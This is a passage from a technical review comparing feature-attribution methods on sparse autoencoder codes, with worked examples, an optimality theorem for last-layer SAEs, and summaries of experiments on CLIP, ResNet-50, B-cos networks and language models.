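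If $F$ is linear, the derivative is the same everywhere, so the choice of codes makes no difference. Most of the methods also agree under a weaker condition, that the output is a sum of separate curves, $F(z) = \sum_i g_i(z_i)$, with no interactions between dimensions. The derivative for dimension $i$ then depends only on $z_i$, and feature ablation, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME without a penalty all give $g_i(z_i) - g_i(0)$. Only input-times-gradient can differ, because it uses the slope at $z_i$ as if $g_i$ were a straight line.

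The error from this assumption can be large. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU that switches on at 10. If the input is 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but input-times-gradient gives the input a score of 10.01. At 9.99 the score is zero. Feature ablation, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the correct score of 0.01. Non-linearity in a single dimension therefore makes input-times-gradient differ from the other methods, and interactions between dimensions can make all the methods differ from each other.

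Interactions also limit what we can learn from any list of scores. Ancona and colleagues define sensitivity-$n$, a property that requires the scores of any $n$ features to add up to the fall in the output when we remove those $n$ together. Feature ablation always has this property for $n = 1$, and integrated gradients has it when $n$ is the total number of features. Ancona and colleagues prove that input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and feature ablation all have it for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly, in which case their scores are identical. With 149 active dimensions there are 149 scores but $2^{149}$ possible removals, so the scores can't add up to the fall in output for every removal unless the network is very simple.

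Their experiments on pixels and words are consistent with this. On a digit classifier, removing pixels in order of their ablation scores lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing them in order of their integrated gradients scores lowered it more. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and predicted the effect of removing words almost perfectly, because each word contributed nearly independently of the others.

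*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* gives a more general version of this argument. It treats four gradient-based and four perturbation-based methods as ways of fitting a linear model to the network over different neighbourhoods of the input. Its "no free lunch" theorem states that for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least the distance between the network and the best linear model. If the network is linear, that distance is zero, and one explanation can fit everywhere.

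### When the two families do disagree

Gradient and perturbation methods also give different attributions for some functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $F = \min(z_1, z_2)$ at $(1, 3)$. A classifier might compute something like this if it needs both wings and a tail to recognise a plane, and its confidence depends on whichever is less visible.

Along the straight line from zero, $z_1$ is the smaller value and the derivative with respect to $z_2$ is zero, so integrated gradients and input-times-gradient both give $(1, 0)$. Removing either dimension reduces the output to zero, so feature ablation gives $(1, 1)$, while Shapley values give $(1/2, 1/2)$. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values here somewhat subjective. The answer $(1, 0)$ is good for finding which dimension limited the score but bad for finding what the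 prediction depended on, since the plane's tail was just as necessary as its wings.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree exactly for some functions with interactions. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that they agree for multilinear functions, which are linear in each dimension when the others are held fixed, and for sums of smooth functions that each depend on one dimension. For example, for a product of $k$ dimensions that all equal 1, the derivative with respect to each dimension along the straight line is $\alpha^{k-1}$, whose average is $1/k$. The Shapley value is also $1/k$, because the dimensions are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1. Both methods are linear in the output, so the result extends to any sum of such products.

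When the output is the product of two dimensions, feature ablation and input-times-gradient both give each dimension the full credit of 1, so each method's scores add up to twice the output. This is appropriate if the scores are meant to show that each dimension is necessary, but a reader who adds them up will overestimate the dimensions' joint effect.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that averaging doesn't solve this problem either. According to the paper, Shapley values match our intuitions when each feature contributes separately, but are conceptually limited when features interact. A score of 1/2 in the saturation example isn't the effect of any particular change to the image's code, since removing one dimension doesn't change the output and removing both lowers it by 1.

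### The optimality theorem for the last layer

The easiest case in a real classifier is an SAE placed just before the final linear layer. Fel and colleagues prove that several methods are optimal there on three tests:

- **Deletion** is the deletion test from the previous section, with zero as the reference value. It measures the area under the curve of outputs, and a smaller area is better.
- **Insertion** starts with all the concepts at zero and adds the most important ones first. A larger area is better.
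- **μFidelity** removes random sets of concepts of a fixed size and calculates the correlation between the sum of their scores and the fall in the output.

By the theorem, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients, feature ablation and RISE all get the best possible result on all three. RISE is another perturbation method that scores a concept by averaging the output over random masks that keep the concept.

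To see why, recall that when only a linear layer with weights $w$ follows the SAE, the logit is a constant plus the sum of the dimensions' contributions:

$$y = \text{constant} + \sum_i c_i, \qquad c_i = z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

With a zero reference, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and feature ablation all give a score of exactly $c_i$. If its masks keep half of each concept on average, RISE gives a constant plus $c_i/2$, so it ranks the concepts in the same order.

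After we delete a set $S$ of dimensions, the logit is $y - \sum_{i \in S} c_i$. For any $k$, deleting the $k$ dimensions with the largest $c_i$ gives the lowest possible logit, so deleting in descending order of $c_i$ gives the smallest possible area under the curve. The same argument works for insertion. Fel and colleagues express it in terms of matroids, a class of problems for which always taking the best next item gives the best overall result.

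For μFidelity, the sum of the scores equals the fall in the logit, so the correlation is 1. With RISE, the sum is half of the fall plus a constant for each removed concept. The correlation is still 1 because every set has the same size, so the constants add the same amount to each sum.

The theorem covers SAE codes because the proof assumes only a linear decoder followed by a linear layer, regardless of how the encoder produced the code. Fel and colleagues list SAEs as one of four types of dictionary, alongside two matrix factorisations and a clustering method. The proof holds for both $F$ and $F_e$, which differ only by a constant here, and it extends to exact Shapley values because they also equal $c_i$.

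The theorem does not cover saliency because the saliency score lacks the factor $z_i$. In the linear example, saliency ranks the inactive third dimension first, so the first deletion has no effect. The outputs are 1.5, 1.5, −0.5 and 0, whereas the best order gives 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. If we remove one dimension at a time, the correlation between the saliency scores and the falls in the output is −0.14 instead of 1.

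"Optimal" here means optimal on these three tests, which all represent absence by zero. They therefore share the problems of deletion tests discussed earlier, and a perfect result doesn't show that zero was a good choice. But the theorem shows that a more elaborate method has no advantage on these tests when the SAE is in this position. The same is true if we attribute the margin between two classes, because the difference between two linear functions is also linear.

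Only a linear layer follows SALVE's SAE, which is on the average-pooled output of a ResNet-18, so the methods should agree there. They can differ for PatchSAE, because its SAE is at the second-to-last layer of a vision transformer and non-linear computation follows it.

### What makes the downstream network non-linear

#### Probabilities

Even when the logit is linear in the code, the probability isn't, so the first thing to check is which output is being attributed. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with a sigmoid, which turns one logit into a probability. Suppose the logit is $z_1 + z_2$, so the probability is 0.5 at the reference. At the code $(50, 0)$ the probability is almost 1, and the first dimension gets credit for the whole increase of 0.5. At $(100, 100)$ the probability is still almost 1, but the two dimensions split the increase and get 0.25 each. The first dimension's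 score has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give those scores. Feature ablation and input-times-gradient would give both dimensions scores of nearly zero at $(100, 100)$, as in the saturation example. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend attributing the logit instead, which keeps the function linear.

#### Normalisation

CLIP compares an image vector $x$ with a text vector $t$ using cosine similarity:

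$$s = \frac{x \cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

Dividing by $\|x\|$ makes every dimension's effect depend on the others, even for an SAE on the final image vector. Suppose two dimensions have perpendicular unit decoder directions, there is no offset, and the text vector points along the first direction. If the code is $(3, 4)$, the image vector has length 5 and the similarity is $3/5 = 0.6$.

Removing the first dimension lowers the similarity to zero, so its ablation score is 0.6. Removing the second raises the similarity to 1, so its score is −0.4. The second dimension is unrelated to the text and lowers the similarity only by making the image vector longer. Input-times-gradient gives 0.384 and −0.384. These scores always sum to zero when there is no offset, because scaling the whole code leaves the similarity unchanged.

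Integrated gradients has a worse problem in this example. The derivatives grow without limit near the zero code, and the integral doesn't converge. A decoder offset usually prevents this, but if the offset is small, the scores can still be large and cancel one another.

If we want to know why CLIP preferred class $c$ to class $k$, there is a simple way around the problem. Dividing by the length of the image vector can't change which class has the higher similarity, so we can attribute the numerator of the difference:

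$$x \cdot \left(\frac{t_c}{\|t_c\|} - \frac{t_k}{\|t_k\|}\right)$$

This is linear in $x$, so for an SAE on the final image vector the theorem applies to it.

Vision transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of an activation vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The division makes this non-linear. The standard ConvNeXt-Tiny applies layer normalisation between average pooling and the final linear layer, so even an SAE on its last feature stage, like Sharma's, doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. The batch normalisation used in ResNets is linear at test time because it uses a fixed mean and variance from training.

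#### Attention

Attention builds each new vector as a weighted sum over positions:

$$o = \sum_p A_p\, v_p$$

The values $v_p$ are linear in the normalised activations, but the weights $A_p$ also depend on the activations, through products and a softmax. A code dimension can therefore affect the output by contributing class evidence to $v_p$, or by changing $A_p$, which affects how much of another position's evidence reaches the output.

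Suppose a dimension for "runway" makes the model attend to the patches that show the plane. The dimension might get a high score for "Boeing 747" even though a runway by itself is no evidence for a 747. This is the product case again, in which feature ablation gives full credit to both the dimension that directs attention and the one that carries the evidence.

#### Earlier layers

An SAE in an earlier layer has more of these steps after it, along with more ReLUs. A network of linear layers and ReLUs is exactly linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off. Removing a weak dimension may switch none of them, in which case input-times-gradient and feature ablation agree exactly. But with more ReLUs after the SAE, a change has more chances to switch one. This fits what Fel and colleagues measured on a ResNet-50: importance scores generally became more faithful towards the end of the network.

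#### Checking a particular network

We can test how close a network is to linear without knowing its architecture. One test is to add up the input-times-gradient scores and compare the total with $F(z) - F(0)$. The total is 3 instead of 2 in the threshold example, and 0 instead of 1 in the saturation example.

Input-times-gradient and feature ablation agree in both of those examples, so checking that they agree isn't enough. A more informative check is to remove a group of dimensions together and compare the fall in the output with the sum of their separate ablation scores. If the two are close for many different groups, the dimensions probably contribute almost independently, and the choice between feature ablation, integrated gradients and Shapley values matters little.

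### FaCT: building a classifier whose contributions add up

Another option is to change the classifier. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) combines an SAE with a type of network whose logits always split exactly into contributions from the code.

The network consists of B-cos layers, which have no offsets. A unit with a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1 computes

$$f(x) = (\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat w, x)|^{B-1}$$

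The cosine makes the output smaller when the input points in a different direction from the weights. The layer is non-linear, but for any given input we can treat the cosine as a number and write the output as a matrix times the input. Multiplying these matrices over all the later layers gives a single matrix for that image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also remove the offsets from a TopK SAE, so the logit for class $c$ becomes

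$$y_c = \sum_k \sum_p \widetilde W_{p,k}(z)\, z_{p,k}$$

where $p$ is the position and $k$ the code dimension. The inner sum is dimension $k$'s contribution. There is also no reconstruction error left over, because the classifier always runs on the SAE's reconstruction. The function we explain is therefore the classifier that makes the prediction, rather than an approximation of it.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues added SAEs with 8,192 or 16,384 dimensions to B-cos versions of a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3% compared with the same networks without SAEs.

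The contributions sum exactly to the output, but they are not the effects of removing dimensions, because the weights $\widetilde W$ depend on the code. For example, if a single B-cos unit with $B = 2$ and $\hat w = (1, 0)$ receives the code $(3, 4)$, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. FaCT's rule assigns 1.8 to the first dimension and 0 to the second, but removing the second dimension would raise the cosine to 1 and the output to 3.

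The other methods divide the same output differently:

| Method | First dimension | Second dimension | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaCT's contributions | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Feature ablation | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

Three different sets of scores add up correctly, so a correct sum doesn't show which set is right. FaCT's contributions describe how the network calculated this output with the weights it used for this image, but not what it would have calculated from a different code.

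Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also ran a deletion test on eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. Deleting dimensions in order of FaCT's contributions lowered the top logit and the accuracy faster than ordering them by saliency or by Sobol indices, which measure how much of the output's variance a dimension accounts for. The gap was larger in earlier layers. In some of these layers, much of the initial fall came from a few dimensions active in every image, but FaCT's contributions still did better when those dimensions were kept.

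This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Saliency ignores how active a dimension is, and the Sobol indices used far fewer samples than usual because the code was so large. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did not compare their contributions with stronger baselines such as input-times-gradient, integrated gradients or feature ablation. FaCT also requires a B-cos network, so it can't explain the predictions of an ordinary pretrained classifier.

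## What tests on image models found

A literature search found no study that runs all seven methods on the SAE code of an image classifier. Most published experiments compare a few of the methods or test only one, and several use a different kind of dictionary instead of an SAE. The closest to a direct comparison tests input-times-gradient against integrated gradients on CLIP, at a point where very little computation follows the code.

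### Gradient scores at CLIP's last layer

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) trained TopK SAEs on the class token output by CLIP's last transformer block. Each SAE has 30,000 dimensions, of which 64 are active at a time. After that block, CLIP only applies layer normalisation and a linear projection, then computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and a text vector. The paper attributed the image's similarity to the name of its class. This output would be linear in the class token without the layer normalisation and the normalisation in the cosine similarity, so the optimality theorem for the last layer almost applies.

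One test compared the two gradient methods with Logit Lens, a shortcut popular in research on language models. Logit Lens passes a dimension's decoder direction through the remaining layers as if it were the whole activation, which produces a vector $v_i$. The dimension's score is the cosine similarity between $v_i$ and the text vector $t$. The score depends only on the decoder direction and the text, so a dimension gets the same score for "golf ball" on every image.

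Dreyer and colleagues also derived how input-times-gradient differs from Logit Lens. If the offset in the layer normalisation is small enough to ignore, then

$$z_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_i} = c_i\, z_i\,\big[\cos(v_i, t) - s\,\cos(v_i, x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the image vector, $s$ is its similarity with the text and $c_i$ is a positive scaling factor. The first term in the brackets is the Logit Lens score. The second is a correction for dimensions that point the same way as the image vector. Making such a dimension stronger mostly lengthens the image vector, which has little effect on its angle with the text.

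The earlier cosine example, with the code $(3, 4)$ and the text along the first direction, shows why the correction matters. Logit Lens gives the two dimensions scores of 1 and 0, and multiplying these scores by activity gives 3 and 0. Neither version gives the second dimension a negative score, although removing that dimension would raise the similarity from 0.6 to 1. Input-times-gradient gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384.

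Dreyer and colleagues tested the rankings on 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes, zeroing the ten highest-scoring dimensions one at a time. They also ran an insertion test. They compared the two gradient methods, Logit Lens, Logit Lens multiplied by activity, activity alone, and a random order of the active dimensions.

Dreyer and colleagues found that the random order did worst across the CLIP models they tested. On their main model, ViT-L/14, input-times-gradient lowered the similarity most in the deletion test and restored it fastest in the insertion test. Over all the models, integrated gradients and activity times Logit Lens did about as well as input-times-gradient on deletion, but activity times Logit Lens often did worse on insertion. They suggest that this is because alignment with the text and interactions between dimensions matter more than activity when few dimensions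 are on.

Integrated gradients generally did best once the test had deleted many dimensions, which makes sense because it also takes account of codes in which much of the evidence is weak. More steps might have improved its results further, since Dreyer and colleagues used only 10 and the derivatives of a cosine similarity can change quickly near the zero code.

Ranking dimensions by activity alone was unreliable. On ViT-L/14 and the larger ViT-H/14, Dreyer and colleagues noticed odd behaviour at the first step, which suggests that some highly active dimensions contribute nothing to the similarity or even lower it. The second dimension in the cosine example is one of these, even though it has the larger value.

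They also tested whether one ranking works for a whole class by averaging each dimension's scores over the class's 50 images. When they averaged over 500 random ImageNet images instead, every ranking that depends on the images got much worse, and Logit Lens performed best. A single list of important dimensions for a class therefore works better when it is computed from images of that class.

The experiment is good evidence that gradient scores work better than activity, but it includes no perturbation method. Feature ablation would have been easy to add, because only 64 dimensions are active and rerunning the last few operations takes little work. It would have shown directly how accurate the first-order estimates are.

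### Unexpected cues, and a test that edits the image

A deletion test uses the same zero reference as the scores it is testing, so it isn't a fully independent check. Dreyer and colleagues avoided this problem by editing the images, after using input-times-gradient to look for cues that CLIP shouldn't rely on.

For each ImageNet class, they recorded the usual range of every dimension's score on about 200 training images. They then took images from other classes that CLIP still matched strongly with the class name, and flagged any dimension that scored more than three standard deviations above its usual mean. After checking these by hand, they had over 220 failures of four kinds:

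- words with two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine
- compound names, such as "Egyptian cat"
- words printed in the image
- accidental visual associations.

A person checked the flagged dimensions, so the count shows that the scores can find real problems, but it doesn't measure how often they flag dimensions wrongly.

In the best-tested case, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate melanoma from other skin lesions, using image vectors from the CLIP model WhyLesion-CLIP. Two of the most influential dimensions for "non-melanoma" responded to a red or pink tint in the background and accounted for an average of 4.9% and 2.8% of the output.

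When the researchers increased the red tint of the test images, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier was treating redness as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. The researchers then trained a second classifier on image vectors to which they had added random amounts of the red direction. Increasing the red tint lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for the first.

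The tint test confirms that the classifier uses redness and that the scores had the right sign. But a tint changes many dimensions at once, so the test can't confirm that 4.9% and 2.8% are the right sizes. It also doesn't show that input-times-gradient works better than the other methods, since feature ablation might have picked out the same two dimensions.

### Earlier layers of a ResNet-50

The methods can disagree more when more of the network comes after the code. The two studies that tested this on image models both used a ResNet-50, and neither used an SAE for the comparison.

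Fel and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to describe the activations after each of four blocks as sums of concept vectors in non-negative amounts. NMF codes are much less sparse than SAE codes. At the penultimate layer, about 44% of the entries were zero, compared with 99.8% in the CLIP codes above. The researchers compared eight attribution methods from a list of nine, which includes saliency, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and feature ablation but not LIME, KernelSHAP or Shapley sampling.

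Averaged over the eight methods and ten ImageNet classes, the scores did better on deletion, insertion and μFidelity tests towards the end of the network. Fel and colleagues published these results as curves without a table, so they give no exact number for the gap between the best and worst methods. Some gap is unavoidable even just before the final linear layer. VarGrad, one of the methods, scores a concept by how much its derivative varies when we add noise to the code. The derivative of a linear function is constant, so VarGrad gives every concept a score of zero there.

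The improvement with depth has two possible causes. Less non-linear computation follows the later blocks, which makes attribution easier. Fel and colleagues also found that the concept dictionaries tended to be better at the last block, and their tests use the reconstruction without adding the error back, so dictionary quality can affect the results. We can't tell from the curves how much the attribution methods and the poorer dictionaries each contribute to the weaker results in the early blocks.

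The other study, by Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, looked at pairs of layers. Instead of attributing a class score, they measured how much each concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later layer. For a later concept with direction $v_t$, the output they attributed is

$$S = \sum_p u_{p,t}\,\cos(\tilde x_p, v_t)$$

Here $\tilde x_p$ is the later layer's activation at position $p$, computed from the reconstructed earlier layer, and $u_{p,t}$ is the strength of the later concept at that position.

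The test then has three steps:

1. Rank the earlier layer's concepts by their attribution scores.
2. Delete or insert them one at a time in that order.
3. After each change, run the network up to the later layer and record the highest cosine similarity with $v_t$ at any position, relative to its original value.

On 100 ImageNet validation images, Kim and colleagues compared integrated gradients with input-times-gradient, a SHAP method and two methods that pass relevance backwards through the network (DeepLIFT and LRP). Integrated gradients gave the steepest fall and the fastest rise. The results are published as curves, with no number for the size of its lead.

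During insertion, the similarity sometimes rose above its original value when the test had added only concepts with positive scores. It fell back to that value once the test added the concepts with negative scores. The sign of a score is therefore informative, and a method that takes absolute values would have mixed the two groups.

Integrated gradients did best, as we would expect with several non-linear layers between the concepts and the output. But the scores explain a sum over all positions, while the test records the maximum at one position. A method could therefore explain the sum perfectly and still do worse on this test than another method.

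Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on the same network but did not use them to compare attribution methods, because the SAEs reconstructed most layers badly. They scored each reconstruction by dividing the length of the error by the length of the activation, so a reconstruction of all zeros would score 1. The SAEs scored between 1.25 and 1.90 in the six earlier layers examined, which is worse than all zeros, and 0.51 and 0.48 in the last two, which is better than the alternatives. For the comparison, Kim and colleagues used cluster centres from bisecting k-means as the concepts, which scored between 0.37 and 0.69, and computed the code with a lasso regression.

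### Adding up dimensions to score patches

Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used input-times-gradient on SAE codes in a method called feature-gradient attribution. The method produces a heatmap of image patches rather than a ranking of code dimensions.

The method starts from TransMM, an existing technique that makes heatmaps for vision transformers by multiplying attention weights by their gradients. For every patch $p$, Šula adds up the input-times-gradient scores of all the SAE dimensions:

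$$s_p = \sum_i z_{p,i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_{p,i}}$$

Patches with an unusually high total get more weight in TransMM's attention maps, and patches with an unusually low total get less.

The chest X-ray and endoscopy models are fine-tuned ViT-B/16 classifiers, and the ImageNet model is a CLIP ViT-B/32. Three measures compare the heatmaps with the effect of changing the image. Faithfulness correlation checks whether the scores of removed patches match the fall in the output. SaCo checks whether groups of patches with higher scores have more influence. Pixel flipping removes patches in order of score, and a lower value is better. The project page, Šula (2025), *Feature-Gradient Attribution*, gives these results for TransMM before and after the change:

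| Images | Faithfulness correlation | SaCo | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.309 → 0.442 | 0.459 → 0.507 | 93.17 → 83.06 |
| Endoscopy | 0.479 → 0.550 | 0.504 → 0.727 | 94.50 → 93.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.314 → 0.358 | 0.250 → 0.337 | 8.83 → 8.52 |

All nine results improved, but the endoscopy figures are uncertain. The project page reports a 44.3% gain on SaCo for endoscopy, while the largest SaCo gain in the thesis is 34.8%. The minimum gain on faithfulness correlation also differs, at 9.7% in the thesis and 14.0% on the page. The page's chest X-ray and ImageNet figures fall within the ranges in the thesis.

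Šula also tested activity and gradients separately and found that the improvement needs both. This agrees with the CLIP results, where ranking by activity alone or by the decoder direction alone did worse than input-times-gradient.

However, better heatmaps don't show that the scores for individual dimensions are right. The supplement to *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, a workshop paper on the same method, shows that the total for a patch simplifies to

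$$s_p = \nabla_p g \cdot D z_p$$

where $\nabla_p g$ is the gradient with respect to that patch's activation. The total depends only on the gradient and the reconstruction $Dz_p$, without its offset. If we divided the same reconstruction among completely different dimensions, the heatmap would be identical. Using the original activation instead of $Dz_p$ would give a version that needs no SAE at all, and the two totals would differ only by the gradient's product with whatever $Dz_p$ leaves out.

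The codes in this study are also less sparse than their name implies. In the three layers used for chest X-rays, a typical patch had between 1,036 and 1,401 active dimensions, while the activation itself has only 768 numbers, so a full list of the scores would be longer than the activation it is supposed to explain. The SAEs still reconstructed the activations well, capturing between 93% and 98% of the variance in the layers used on the three datasets. The failure on ResNet-50 is therefore not typical of SAEs on early layers.

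The best setting for how strongly the totals change the heatmap also depended on the measure, even with the same dimensions and gradients. On ImageNet validation images, raising this strength setting from 2 to 20 improved SaCo from 0.340 to 0.426 and faithfulness correlation from 0.321 to 0.360, but worsened pixel flipping from 8.149 to 8.515.

Some examples involve single dimensions. One responds to watermarks and other printed text, and often lowers the scores of patches containing text in photographs of odometers and photocopiers, where the text is irrelevant to the class. Another responds to faces and lowers their scores in photographs of lab coats and snorkels. *Feature-Gradient Attribution* drew its examples from the 100 images that improved most, so they show how the method can help but do not test the dimension scores.

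### Blurring a patch and zeroing a dimension

The aircraft study by Sharma compares two ways of testing the same dimensions. For each of his eight hand-picked dimensions, he took the 50 test patches on which it was most active. He then either blurred part of the image or zeroed the dimension in the code, and ran the same test on a random patch or dimension as a control. The table shows the average fall in the true class's logit, with the share of images whose predicted class changed in brackets:

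| Change | Selected | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 (1.5%) | 0.080 (0.5%) |
| Blur a 3 × 3 block of patches | 4.503 (22.0%) | 1.074 (4.5%) |
| Zero the dimension at one position | 0.007 (0%) | 0.000 (0%) |
| Zero the dimension everywhere | 0.098 (0%) | 0.000 (0%) |

Blurring the 3 × 3 block lowered the logit 46 times as much as zeroing the dimension at every position. The effect of blurring suggests that these dimensions mark evidence the classifier depends on, but the effect of zeroing suggests that it barely needs any of the dimensions themselves.

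The main reason is that zeroing removes one decoder direction and leaves every other dimension unchanged, while blurring the landing gear weakens every dimension that responds to wheels, struts or the underside of the fuselage. This fits Sharma's suggestion that the classifier spreads its evidence over several dimensions.

Blurring also affects more than the chosen position, because the convolutions before the SAE combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. When Sharma blurred only the patch where a dimension was most active, its value there fell by 0.310. When he blurred the surrounding patches as well, it fell by 1.578, about five times as much, so most of the dimension's activation at that patch depended on the surrounding patches.

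Both controls have weaknesses. A random patch may show nothing but sky, so part of the gap between selected and random patches may be the difference between blurring an aircraft and blurring the background. A randomly chosen dimension is probably inactive on most images, so zeroing it there changes nothing. A fairer control would be another active dimension with a similar value.

The two tests rank the eight dimensions differently. In Sharma's results, the rank correlation between the effect of blurring the 3 × 3 block and the effect of zeroing the dimension everywhere is −0.07. One dimension mostly responds to flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wings. Blurring its patches had the largest effect of all eight, a fall of 5.846, and changed the predicted class on 54% of images. Zeroing the dimension had the smallest effect, a fall of 0.012. Eight hand-picked dimensions are too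 few to estimate the correlation well, but this example shows that the patches a dimension points to can strongly affect the prediction even when the dimension itself has little effect.

Blurring therefore can't show whether a dimension's ablation score is right. A more direct test would blur the region, restore the dimension's original values and measure how much of the logit comes back. This would show how much of the lost evidence passes through that dimension. Sharma suggests zeroing groups of related dimensions to see whether the rest of the evidence is in the dimensions that respond to the same part of the plane.

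### Which methods have a direct comparison

Broader comparisons exist for pixels. Chen and colleagues compared KernelSHAP, Shapley sampling and LIME using the same number of model runs for each, and added saliency for images. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) covers six of the seven methods on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, if we count its version of SHAP as KernelSHAP. However, it measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and a method could be perfectly stable without being faithful if it gave every image the same scores.

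The table lists which of the seven methods each study used, and what it scored:

| Study | What gets the scores | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyer and colleagues | SAE dimensions in CLIP | Input-times-gradient, integrated gradients |
| Sharma | SAE dimensions in ConvNeXt-Tiny | Feature ablation |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | SAE dimensions in B-cos networks | Saliency |
| Fel and colleagues | NMF concepts in ResNet-50 | At least three of saliency, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and feature ablation |
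| Kim and colleagues | k-means concepts in ResNet-50 | Input-times-gradient, integrated gradients, a SHAP method |
| Chen and colleagues | Parts of the input image | Saliency, LIME, KernelSHAP, Shapley sampling |
| *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* | Pixels | All except Shapley sampling |

Only the first three rows cover SAE dimensions. In these rows, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients are the only two of the seven methods that appear in the same experiment. Saliency and feature ablation each appear without any of the other six, and LIME, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling don't appear. Kim and colleagues did run KernelSHAP on SAE dimensions from CLIP, but they used it to score image patches.

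The pixel results are a poor substitute for tests on code dimensions, because a single pixel usually affects the prediction far less than a code dimension does. Masking random pixels also produces a speckled image, which may affect a network quite differently from switching off a few code dimensions. A method that is too noisy for pixels might work well on a short code.

The most useful missing experiment, and one of the simplest, is to compute both input-times-gradient and feature ablation for the same active dimensions of one image classifier at several depths. This would show where the gradient estimate stops being a good replacement for removing the dimension. So far, measurements of this kind on SAE codes come from language models.

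## What tests on language models add

Researchers attach SAEs to language models the same way they attach them to image classifiers, and the formulas for the seven attribution methods don't change. The output is the score for a possible next token (a word or part of a word) instead of for a class, and the code has one row per token instead of one per image patch.

Several studies on language models compare attributions with the measured effects of changing single dimensions, a comparison that is missing for image classifiers. Two of them seem to contradict each other. In one, gradient scores nearly always predict whether removing a dimension raises or lowers the output, while in the other, attributions have little relation to the measured effects.

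### Predicting single ablations from gradients

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capital cities and simple arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They zeroed one dimension at every token except the first, kept the reconstruction error fixed, and compared the change in the output with the input-times-gradient estimate for the same prompt. Among ablations that had any effect, the estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

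The best evidence on whether the gradient gets the size of an effect right, not just its sign, comes from steering, which adds a multiple of a dimension's decoder direction to the activation. With small steps, the typical measured slope matched the gradient to within about 0.1%. When the step was as large as the dimension's highest observed activity, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly every dimension. At five times that size, the measured slope usually differed from the gradient by more than half. An ablation changes a dimension by no more than its own activity, so it mostly stays in the range where the gradient estimate works.

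Finding the most important dimension is harder. The dimension with the largest gradient score also had the largest measured steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons. This supports the usual advice to shortlist dimensions by first-order score and then check the top ones by ablation.

Gradient scores are also much better than activity alone at finding the dimensions that a model's answers depend on. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B reading-comprehension questions that it could already answer correctly, then zeroed the highest-ranked SAE dimensions. After they removed the ten most active dimensions, 91.8% of the answers still matched exactly, compared with 51.2% after they removed the top ten by input-times-gradient. Removing only the top dimension left 94.8% of the answers correct when dimensions were ranked by activity and 80.5% when they were ranked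 by input-times-gradient. This agrees with the CLIP results, where activity was an unreliable guide, but the test uses the same zero reference as the scores and compares no other attribution method.

### Attributions that agree with each other

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a 32,768-dimension SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and took the code at the last token of sentences from film reviews. They then trained two probes (small classifiers) on these codes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The linear probe was 76.1% accurate. The other probe, a neural network with 32 hidden units, used only 116 commonly active dimensions and was 73.5% accurate.

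The study attributed the probes' outputs using integrated gradients, input-times-gradient and SHAP. For the neural probe it used DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by passing contributions backward through the network, so it doesn't test KernelSHAP or Shapley sampling. The reference was either the average of the codes from 100 training sentences or the codes themselves.

For the linear probe, the three methods gave identical scores, as the algebra requires. For the neural probe, the rank correlations between methods were:

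- 0.80 between integrated gradients and input-times-gradient
- 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP
- 0.42 between SHAP and input-times-gradient.

Xie and Al-Moubayed then steered GPT-2 along each of the 116 dimensions at the last token. They measured the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". The table shows how well each score's size predicted the size of this change, and how well its signed value predicted the direction. An asterisk marks correlations that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests:

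| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural | Input-times-gradient | 0.197 | −0.031 |

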